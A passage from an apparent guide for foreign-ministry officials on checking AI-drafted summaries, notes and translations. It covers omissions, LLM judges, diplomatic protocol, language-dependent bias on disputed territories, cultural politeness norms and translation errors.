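A summary can pass all these checks and still omit the reservation in the annex. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how often AI summaries leave out or invent information, because hospitals already use AI to summarise patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 of these summaries and found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. A reviewer who checked only the claims in the summaries could have found at most the 5 hallucinations.

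To find omissions, the reviewer should read the source before the summary, with a particular reader in mind. Someone who reads a fluent summary first will probably search the report for the subjects it mentions. If the minister is about to meet Belmar's ambassador, the reviewer goes through the report, including its annexes and footnotes, and lists each decision, condition, deadline, objection and reservation that could affect the meeting. The reviewer then opens the summary and marks each point as present, partly present or absent.

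A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a missing point is not always an error. The reviewer has to ask whether knowing the point would change what the minister does or says. Answering that requires knowing what the meeting is for, so whoever requested the summary should approve the list.

### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows how much checking achieves. Assume that a summary has 25 claims and that each has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. These numbers are for illustration and do not describe any particular tool. If *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong and *n* is the number of claims, the chance of at least one error is

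1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 64%

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors leaves one in five, which reduces *p* from 4% to 0.8% for every claim checked.

| What the reviewer does | Chance that the summary still contains an error |
|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 64% |
| Checks 10 claims and catches 80% of their errors | 50% |
| Checks all 25 and catches a third of the errors | 49% |
| Checks all 25 and catches 80% | 18% |
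| Checks all 25 and catches 95% | 5% |

Checking only ten of the 25 claims achieves little because the other 15 are as risky as before. The chance that at least one error remains is 50% (1 − 0.992¹⁰ × 0.96¹⁵). Choosing the ten claims most likely to be wrong helps a lot. Suppose the ten claims with names, numbers, dates and conditions each have an 8% chance of being wrong and the other 15 about 1.3%, so that the average is still 4%. Checking those ten reduces the chance of a remaining error to 30%.

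An 80% catch rate may be optimistic. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At that rate, a reviewer who checks everything does no better than one who checks ten claims well. These percentages all exclude omissions.

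In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the software cut off the annexes, or the model confused the two governments, several claims will be wrong together. Suppose nine summaries in ten have a 2% error rate per claim and the tenth has a 22% rate, which again averages 4%. Only 46% of summaries then contain an error, but those with the 22% rate average more than five errors each.

Clustering also makes a small check more informative, because finding one error makes others in the same summary more likely. This would not be true if errors were independent. With an 80% catch rate, a reviewer who checks ten claims would find at least one error in 86% of the bad summaries but in only 15% of the others. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore check the remaining claims.

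### A second model as the checker

Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to check the first one's output. The judge has to be given the source as well as the output. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages about building costs and replied that the passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor. The reply sounded careful, and a judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified the price range in the first one.

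Kumar and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged a large set of claims that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The three models scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The source made far more difference than the choice of model, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

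The judge doesn't need the whole document to check a claim. In one test, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source. But selecting passages this way doesn't help it find omissions, because the passages closest to the summary's claims are the ones the summary has already covered. On news articles, adding a good reference summary removed most of the precision gained from including the source, so an official should not attach a colleague's summary as a guide.

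Models that have the source can check individual claims about as well as a careful person. In two samples of about 100 claims each, the three model judges in the YouTube study agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of them. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that one annotator found unsupported.

### Why models miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tested omissions directly, using pairs of medical notes in which one note was complete and the other had a fact removed, added or altered. They tried eight ways of asking one GPT-family model to score the notes. The model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was in the text, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

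This is probably because an omission leaves no words for the model to examine. Asking "Is anything missing?" therefore doesn't help much, and neither did voting or rewording the question. The most effective remedy resembled the human procedure above. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then looked for each fact in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told a model to do both steps, with time to reason, raised those figures to 36.9% and 6.2%, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

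Average scores barely distinguished complete notes from faulty ones. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and faulty ones 92.9%. A rule that flagged any note missing even one critical fact caught almost three times as many faulty notes as an average score did, with the same rate of false alarms. A ministry's checklist should likewise fail any summary that omits a reservation, however many other points it includes.

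The omissions hardest to catch were facts that the note still mentioned elsewhere, and the long prompt caught only 4 of 57. The diplomatic equivalent is a summary that ends "despite Belmar's reservation" after dropping the paragraph that explained the reservation. Most of the judge models ran without reasoning. Allowing it improved some of them, so newer models may do better.

### Software that starts from the source

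The checking software also has to identify which facts matter. *OmitEHR*, a paper from a Stanford team, describes a system that learned this from 5,000 hospital stays with summaries written by clinicians. The system ranks the sentences in a new patient's records by how likely a clinician would be to include them in a summary, takes the top 100, and uses a language model to find those that the AI summary does not cover. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 patients. An average of 5.6 per summary were real omissions according to at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when a general model chose the important sentences. Each check took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents.

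A foreign ministry could try the same with its archive, which holds decades of reports and the briefs officials wrote from them. The system would also learn those officials' habits, including any subject they routinely ignored. It might then miss a crucial sentence because nothing like it has come up before.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, took a different approach. Their method changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely a model then finds the same summary. For a summary *S*, the original source *X* and the altered source *X′*, the change is

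Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Suppose "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "nearly two thirds" in the source. A summary that includes the first figure should become much less likely, and one that omits it should hardly change. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Averaged over several altered versions, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best method that used only the text scored 0.640. However, Δ also changed when they reworded the source without changing its meaning. After they corrected for this, a version using one alteration at a time scored only 0.591 to 0.624.

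Without that correction, the single-alteration version did best on quantities, at 0.888. It scored 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on the reasons for decisions, which diplomats often care about more. The test used only small open models and short extracts, and someone still had to choose which fact to look for. For now, a ministry should not rely on the method to approve summaries.

Language models can also be unreliable at checking summaries of long documents. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three language models score summaries of 17 long US government reports for coverage. Whether the models worked alone or together, their scores barely correlated with experts' judgements (0.02 at best), while a much simpler automatic measure reached 0.58. The models were small and are now old, so a current checker may do better, but the result is a reason to test it on long reports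 before using it.

### Shared blind spots

Adding more models as checkers helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The researchers also made ten judges from five smaller open models by prompting each in two styles. These ten had an average correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

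Nobody has shown that the same correlation applies to checking summaries, but it can illustrate the effect of two checkers missing the same errors. If each checker misses 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, the share would be 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 13%, which is over three times as many. The second checker would still catch some of the errors the first one missed.

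The correlation was weaker between models of different strength, at only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Even so, the majority vote of a mixed group of 11 judges was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest, because weaker models make more errors.

A person may be a better second checker than another model. In the experiment with doctors that Fox and colleagues cite, people, unlike the models, caught omissions about as often as other errors. A sensible division of work is for a model to check every claim against its source passage while an official lists the points the summary must include. The official then checks the claims the model flagged and a few that it passed.

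### Full checking, sampling or the original

| Method | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim, then check for omissions | The text will leave the ministry or support a decision | Takes at least as long as reading the source |
| Check the riskiest claims | Internal background whose readers can return to the source | Misses most omissions |
| Check random claims from many summaries | Measuring a tool's error rate | Makes no individual summary safe |
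| Read the original | The source is short, or its exact wording matters | Every reader has to spend the time |

Fully checking a summary against its source saves reading time for the reviewer's colleagues, but not for the reviewer. If one official spends two hours checking a summary that 30 colleagues then read instead of a 100-page report, the ministry saves far more time than the check took. If only the reviewer will use the summary, reading the report is usually better.

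For a short document, checking 25 claims at an assumed two minutes each takes 50 minutes. In that time, an official reading at two minutes a page could read 25 pages and would also understand the context.

When the aim is to measure a tool, the sample should cover many summaries, because errors cluster. The formula behind the 3.5 judges also works for claims. If *m* claims come from one summary and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they are worth

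m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, checking all 25 claims in each of eight summaries gives as much information as about 59 independent claims. Checking five claims in each of 40 summaries is the same amount of work, 200 claims, but is worth about 143.

An official who will negotiate from a document or quote it to another government should read the original, at least for the clauses in dispute. A summary that correctly reports withdrawal "from occupied territories" would pass a claim-by-claim check, but an official who read only the summary would not know that the English and French texts differ.

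## Diplomatic protocol: names, titles and set formulas

Protocol needs a separate check against current lists and rules, because a letter that matches an outdated file can address a minister who left office last month. The reviewer checks who holds the office now, how to address that person, and what the state's official name is. They also check whether the wording recognises a government or a claim to territory, whether names appear in the right order, and whether the opening and closing formulas suit the document.

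The United Nations *Correspondence Manual* (2000) gives staff rules on most of these points. Many differ from what other organisations do, so they are a good guide to where a language model is likely to make mistakes.

### Opening and closing formulas

A UN note verbale usually opens with either the Secretary-General presenting his compliments to a permanent representative (a state's ambassador to the UN) or the Secretariat presenting its compliments to a permanent mission (the ambassador's office). The sender determines whether the note is addressed to the person or the office, and no department may send one in its own name. If an official asks a model for a note from a department to an ambassador, the model will probably write one that sounds correct, even though it breaks this rule.

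Most diplomatic notes end by renewing "the assurances of its highest consideration". UN notes normally have no closing formula. A model that has learned mainly from non-UN notes will tend to add one, because it follows the most common usage rather than the official one. This particular mistake is harmless, and the manual supplies wording for officials who want a closing.

National conventions can also conflict with the UN's. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Handbook* (2002) requires drafters to answer a note in the form in which it arrived. If a note mixes two forms, drafters classify it by its first two words, treating it as a note verbale if it begins "The Ambassador" and as a memorandum if it begins "The Embassy". At the UN, however, a note from one office to another is a note verbale. An instruction to "write a note verbale" therefore doesn't specify whose rules apply,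 but including a recent approved example from the right organisation makes this clear.

Officials sometimes ask a drafting tool for the wrong kind of document. The United Nations' *Manual of Protocol* (2021) requires missions to announce appointments, promotions and departures by letter and to use notes verbales only for routine matters, such as new contact details. A tool asked for "a note verbale announcing our new counsellor" will most likely produce a well-written one, but the mission should send a letter instead.

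### Titles, state names and precedence

In formal letters, UN staff write "His Excellency" or "Her Excellency" in full, never "H.E.", and in the address they use a person's function, not their rank. An informal letter may begin "Dear Mr. Ambassador" but not "Dear Ambassador Smith". The forbidden forms are common elsewhere, so a model may well produce them.

Some languages also express respect through pronouns and verb endings. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) compared how often Wikipedia and several language models used honorific forms in Hindi and Bengali. Wikipedia used them 86.6% of the time in Hindi and 77.9% in Bengali. GPT-4o used them only 56.1% of the time in one Hindi translation task, but most of the models used them more often than Wikipedia in Bengali. These models are now old, and Wikipedia's usage is not a standard for diplomatic protocol. Still, a model may be too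 familiar in one language and too formal in another, so its output needs a separate check in each.

Official state names can change faster than ordinary usage. In 2022 the Turkish government asked the UN to call the country Türkiye, but decades of English text contain "Turkey", so a model can revert to the older name halfway through a letter. The UN keeps an authoritative list of state names that sets their spelling and listing order.

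Precedence, the order in which people or states appear, often depends on facts that are unavailable to a model. When a mission registers a new diplomat with the UN, it states where that person ranks among its staff, so two counsellors with identical titles have a definite order that their titles don't show. Other rules are public and easy to supply to a model. If a government addresses a communication to several UN office-holders, the United Nations' *Editorial Manual* puts the Secretary-General first and the president of the General Assembly second. Alphabetical order depends on the language, since Germany comes after France in English but before it in French, as Allemagne.

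### How StateChat lost 13 months

On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. The State Department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and asked staff who had built custom versions on Claude to switch by 6 March. The reason was political and unrelated to the quality of either model's writing.

StateChat's switch from Claude to GPT-4.1 moved its knowledge cutoff from June 2025 back to May 2024. Briefly's date for GPT-4.1 comes from an internal document, and its date for Claude comes from an unnamed source. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* adds that the loss of data might be temporary.

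Between those two dates, in January 2025, Marco Rubio replaced Antony Blinken as secretary of state. He was still in office in July 2026, when he sent the cable described in The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk*. Unless it is given the current name, a model whose data ends in May 2024 would most likely put Blinken's name at the bottom of a letter from the secretary. State Department staff would notice that mistake, but far fewer of them would notice the same mistake about the foreign minister of a country their desk writes to twice a year.

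The department can prevent this error without changing the model. If the input includes a list of office-holders with the line "Secretary of State: Marco Rubio, since January 2025", Rubio becomes by far the most likely name for the model to write. As with the parking note, an old precedent in the input can still lead the model to use the old name. The list should therefore be dated, and the instructions should tell the model to follow the list wherever an older document differs.

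Someone also has to maintain the list. The UN's protocol service keeps lists of heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. Its page of *notes verbales* includes a 2025 request to missions for updated names, so even these lists depend on governments reporting changes.

Keeping Claude would have reduced the problem but not solved it, because its data was already nine months old by March 2026. Every model has a data cutoff, and some changes of office happen on a fixed date. A letter of credentials, with which a government appoints its ambassador to the UN, must address the Secretary-General by name. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a draft addressed to him will be wrong from 1 January 2027.

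### House rules that change overnight

On 22 September 2026, shortly after Trump told the UN General Assembly that he was renaming artificial intelligence, staff at the State Department's bureau for international organisations received an email. It instructed them to write "super intelligence", or "SI" for short, in all documents and positions, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). US representatives used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day.

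*State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a cable in October extended the rule to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department, but exempted legal language and historical records. The rule could not have been in the training data of any model trained before September, and the original email was internal. The tool needs the exceptions as well as the rule, because replacing the words automatically would create new errors, such as altering the title of an existing UN resolution on artificial intelligence.

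The State Department already has a tool for supplying written rules, FAMsearch, which answers policy questions from its 30,000-page Foreign Affairs Manual, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. Such a tool can find a rule only after someone has added it to the manual. Until then, the drafter has to put the new instruction in the request.

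### Disputed territories in different languages

The name used for a disputed place can imply a position on who owns it, and a model's answer about ownership may depend on the language of the question. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested this with BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked models each question in English and in the claimant countries' languages, 49 languages in all. Many of the models are now outdated, but the method shows the problem clearly.

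The researchers used a Wikipedia list to identify the country that controls each territory. They then measured how often GPT-4 named that country when asked in that country's language and when asked in a rival claimant's. The gap is the difference between the two shares, divided by the share for the rival's language. They also tried telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper or as a citizen of the country whose language they were using.

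| Instruction to GPT-4 | Controlling country's language | Rival claimant's language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 22% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10% |
| Answer as a citizen | 80.6% | 60.3% | 34% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the average gap, but its effects on the three disputes that the researchers examined closely are a reason for a ministry not to add something like it to every request. On Crimea, GPT-4 had answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, and the instruction made it answer "Ukraine" in both. On Taiwan and the Golan Heights, GPT-4 had given the same answer in both languages, and the instruction made the answers differ.

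*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media, which can describe the same event differently from country to country. In coverage of Crimea's 2014 referendum, Russian state media report 96–97% support for "reunification", while Ukrainian state media describe an "illegitimate annexation". A model trained on both will probably associate each description with the language in which it appears more often.

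Current models still show the effect, although it has changed. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The statements formed ten matched pairs, each with one statement favouring Russia's position and one favouring Ukraine's, and two of the pairs concerned Crimea. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 to 100.

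The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much more strongly in Ukrainian (a score of −70) than in Swedish (−54), Russian (−45) or Mandarin (−43). Unlike GPT-4 on Crimea, the models did not switch sides between Russian and Ukrainian. However, the test measured agreement with arguments, and a model that agrees with Ukraine's claim could still use a Russian place name in a letter.

A ministry cannot choose a model on its benchmark score alone, because the benchmark may reward a political position that the ministry's government does not hold. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and in English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided phrases associated with Beijing's position.

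| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring takes Taipei's position as the correct one. For a foreign ministry whose government recognises Beijing, calling Taiwan a sovereign country in an official note would be a serious error, so GPT-5.2's perfect score could be a reason for more care. The evidence of language bias is also weaker than the paper's count of 15 biased models suggests, because five of the 17 models gave identical results in both languages, leaving 12. The test had only ten questions, and the difference between languages was statistically significant for one model, DeepSeek Chat.

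None of these tests can determine which name a ministry should use, because that depends on its government's policy. The official has to supply the approved wording in every language in which the note will go out. Translation is a weak point, because officials may check the English carefully but leave the Russian place name to the tool.

### What nobody has tested

There appears to be no published test of whether language models know diplomatic protocol. This is unsurprising, since Pozniak and Sania found few foreign-policy tests of any kind. Kilburg's claim that AI lacks an experienced diplomat's understanding of protocol is plausible, but nobody has measured how often AI or experienced diplomats get titles wrong.

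*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) comes closest to testing a draft. Models wrote diplomatic statements for particular countries at the UN, and software compared them with the real ones. The two best models scored 0.623 for similarity of meaning, but all the models scored poorly for shared wording, which the researchers take as a weakness in exact terminology. That may be right, but the measure scores a harmless synonym in much the same way as a wrong title, so a correct statement could also score poorly.

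*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests four open models on countries' official names and current leaders in four languages. This covers part of a protocol check, but answering a direct question about a leader is easier than getting the leader's name right in a letter on another subject.

A ministry could write its own test in a few days. It might ask a tool for 100 short notes, including some to offices whose holders have recently changed and some that mention disputed places, and have the protocol office mark them. Junior staff should write the same notes under the same time limit, so that the ministry can compare the tool's error rate with theirs.

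### One note with five errors

Suppose that Belmar became a republic in 2025 and appointed a new foreign minister, Ilse Tarn, in 2026. Arden and Belmar both claim an island that Arden calls Sker and Belmar calls Saint Oda. An official in Arden asks a tool to invite Belmar's foreign minister to a reception, and attaches only an old file on a joint fisheries survey. The tool returns this:

> The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Arden presents its compliments to the Embassy of the Kingdom of Belmar and has the honour to invite His Excellency Otto Renn, Minister for Foreign Affairs, to a reception on 4 June 2027 to mark the end of the joint fisheries survey off Saint Oda. We would be grateful for a reply by 14 May. The Minister will speak after the Ambassador of Corvan. The Ministry avails itself of this opportunity to renew to the Embassy the assurances of its highest consideration.

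| The draft | The correction | Likely effect of the error | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the Kingdom of Belmar" | "the Republic of Belmar" | Offends the new government, and the embassy may return the note | Current list of state names |
| "His Excellency Otto Renn" | "Her Excellency Ilse Tarn" | Invites the wrong person | Current list of ministers |
| "off Saint Oda" | Deleted | Belmar can cite Arden's use of its name for the island | Protocol office and legal adviser |
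| "We would be grateful" | "The Ministry would be grateful" | Looks careless in a third-person note | A search for "we" and "our" |
| "after the Ambassador of Corvan" | Deleted until the protocol office sets the order | Ranks a foreign minister below an ambassador | Protocol office |

The island's name could do the most damage. It is also the hardest of the five to notice, because the name and the place are both real, the name probably came from one of Belmar's own papers in the file, and the sentence is true. The closing formula is correct for Arden, so a reviewer used to UN practice should leave it unchanged.

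### What a lookup can settle

An ordinary program can catch three of the five errors, because finding them takes no judgement. It can compare names and titles with a dated list, flag first-person words in a third-person note, and check the opening formula against a template. The drafter should still see each change, because a person with the right name may hold two offices or be attending in a private capacity.

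These lookups would help human drafters just as much. The UN's instruction to "take great care" over titles dates from 2000, long before chatbots, so it was meant to prevent human mistakes. In 2006, for example, when President Hu Jintao visited the White House, an announcer introduced China's national anthem as that of the Republic of China, which is Taiwan's official name.

Someone who knows what the ministry wants has to check for the other two errors. A list can show that Sker and Saint Oda are names for the same disputed island, but an official has to decide whether to use Arden's name, give both, or avoid mentioning the island. The protocol office may also change the usual speaking order, for example because a minister has to leave early.

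The need to consult is clearest when recognition is in doubt. UN staff who are unsure whether they may write to a government not on the approved list must consult the Office of Legal Affairs on legal questions, or the office responsible for the region or subject on political ones. After a coup, an up-to-date list might name the new rulers' foreign minister. Using that title in a note could imply that the sender recognises the new rulers, while writing to the previous minister could imply that it does not, so the desk should get an answer before the tool drafts anything.

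## Cultural knowledge and language

Culture governs how people receive a blunt refusal, a joke or an early apology, and most of its rules are unwritten. The protocol office can tell an official how to address a foreign minister, but no list can predict how she will react to what the official says. "We will study your proposal" may be a promise in one capital and a polite refusal in another. A condolence letter that mentions God may comfort one family and offend another. A toast to "our long shared history" has a different meaning in a country that the guest's country once ruled.

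An official cannot attach a list of these rules to a request, as they could a list of ministers, so either the model learned them in training or a person has to supply them.

### Polite but wrong

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean their words literally. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger to be his guest. The passenger should insist on paying, so replying "That's very kind, thank you" and getting out is a mistake.

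*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 450 short role-plays set in Iran. The models responded correctly 34% to 42% of the time when custom called for taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, and 76% to 93% of the time when directness was the right choice. In three groups of 11 people, native Persian speakers scored 81.8%, heritage speakers (who typically learn the language from family abroad) 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. The models therefore handled taarof about as well as the non-Iranians did.

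Most of the wrong answers were polite. A program that detects politeness rated 84.5% of one model's replies polite, but only 41.7% of them met Persian expectations. A reviewer from outside the culture would probably approve the polite but wrong answers too. A summarisation tool that lacks the same cultural knowledge could report a ritual offer made in Tehran as a real concession.

Writing the role-plays in Persian raised every model's score by 11 to 33 points. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%. Some of the models evidently had knowledge that they did not use when the request was in English.

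### Whose values are the default

If an official asks for "a warm letter" and says nothing about the reader, the model will write one that resembles most warm letters in its training data. Much of that data is in English, and a large share of it comes from a few rich countries. The people who rated the model's answers during later training may have added their own preferences.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. They placed the answers on a map of the values of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from concern with security to concern with self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o, added in a later version of the paper, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from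 Jordan.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a named country cut the average distance between its answers and those of people in that country from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36. But the instruction failed to help in 29% of cases. For Finland, where GPT-4o's ordinary answers already resembled those of Finns, the distance grew to 2.43.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. They also used software to search for a better instruction. A language model proposed many wordings, and the software kept the one that brought the answers closest to the survey results. The team then tested that wording on countries not used in the search. The table shows the average distance from the survey results,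 with the most successful version of the search in the last column.

| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of …" | Instruction found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Adding one line to the prompt to name the country helped every model. The search did better than that line for four of the five models, but it needs survey results to optimise for, and a ministry has no survey of how Jordanians receive condolence letters. All the questions were in English and had fixed answers. A model that chooses the same answer as a typical Jordanian may still write a letter that a Jordanian finds cold. A foreign minister may also react differently from a typical citizen.

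Newer models still make countries look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey measured how acceptable each society found 150 combinations of a behaviour, such as talking or flirting, and a situation. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate these results. The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the survey results did.

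The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on talking, which matters more to diplomats. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the researchers asked in English or in Arabic, so "Write this for an Arab reader" is a poor instruction.

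The survey also has a weakness, because about 70% of the respondents were students. Asking in the local language helped much less across all the societies tested than it had with taarof.

### Words without an equivalent

A word can also lose its political meaning in an accurate translation. Zaghouani (2026) argues in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* that models are usually good at conveying literal content, sometimes imitate the local style of argument, and are much less reliable at conveying political concepts.

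Zaghouani cites fieldwork in Senegal in the 1990s, which found that Wolof speakers used *demokaraasi* mainly for solidarity and collective security, and less for choosing between candidates. Another of his examples is the Arabic *shura*, or consultation, which carries a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" does not. If a summary uses the nearest English word, a minister will assume the English meaning. Zaghouani also warns that models can misread irony or honorific address as support for the person addressed. An embassy summary might then report a critic's formal courtesy to a president as loyalty.

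The paper proposes a framework and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often models make these mistakes. An official can reduce the risk by asking the tool to keep contested political terms in the original language and explain each one briefly.

### The writer's own voice

Cultural defaults affect the sender as well as the recipient. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

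With AI suggestions, Indian and American texts became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. The AI moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style more than it moved Americans towards the Indians' style, although both shifts were small. One Indian writer without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali. Another, with AI, wrote about family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth", much of which would also fit Christmas.

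The researchers also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on texts written without AI to 83.5% on those written with it. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Answering "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. The emails were leave requests, which contain no festivals or dishes, so the AI had apparently changed the writing style itself. The AI's suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, so corrected grammar did not explain the overall convergence.

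The sample was small, but writing an email to a superior is close to official work. An Indian diplomat writing to Washington may be glad to sound familiar there, but the same style could seem distant in a letter to Kathmandu, and the sender might not notice the change in style. This risk is separate from that of suggestions altering the writer's opinions, though starting from the official's own rough text should help with both.

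### Translation into less-resourced languages

AI systems are much better at literal translation. Tencent's Hunyuan team compared its own translation models with other systems in *Hy-MT3* (2026). The scores below, out of 100, are for translation between English and other languages. The second column covers 64 languages with less training text.

| System | Better-resourced languages | Less-resourced languages |
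|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Hy-MT3-30B | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen-MT-Flash | 90.1 | 72.4 |
| Volcano Translator | 86.2 | 52.1 |

The best general models perform almost as well in the less-resourced languages as in better-resourced ones, while some dedicated translation services perform much worse. An embassy should therefore find out which system its staff actually use.

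These scores came from two other AI models and may be too generous. A second scoring method showed a larger drop for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 91.8 to 88.1. For translation between Mandarin and five languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, the two methods gave the same model scores of 92 and 72, so at least one method is probably unreliable for those languages.

The test sentences may also be too easy. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), a report on a yearly translation competition, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Tencent's previous model scored 92 on the better-resourced languages, but on 5,000 real texts, 56% of its translations contained an inaccuracy and 21% left something out or added something. With the new model, the share with omissions or additions falls by 74%, to about one text in 18.

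### A condolence message in Kannada

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a condolence message in Kannada, the local language, for the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's software automatically translated the post into English. The translation read "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away", according to Orie's CNN story *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*.

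Siddaramaiah warned that such errors were "especially dangerous when it comes to official communication" (quoted in The Week, *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, 2025). His media adviser asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was accurate, and to work with Kannada experts. On 17 July Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem.

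When the BBC checked the post the next day, the corrected translation read "senior actress B Sarojadevi who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects" (*Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*). The correction identified the right person as having died, but wrongly described her as the one paying last respects.

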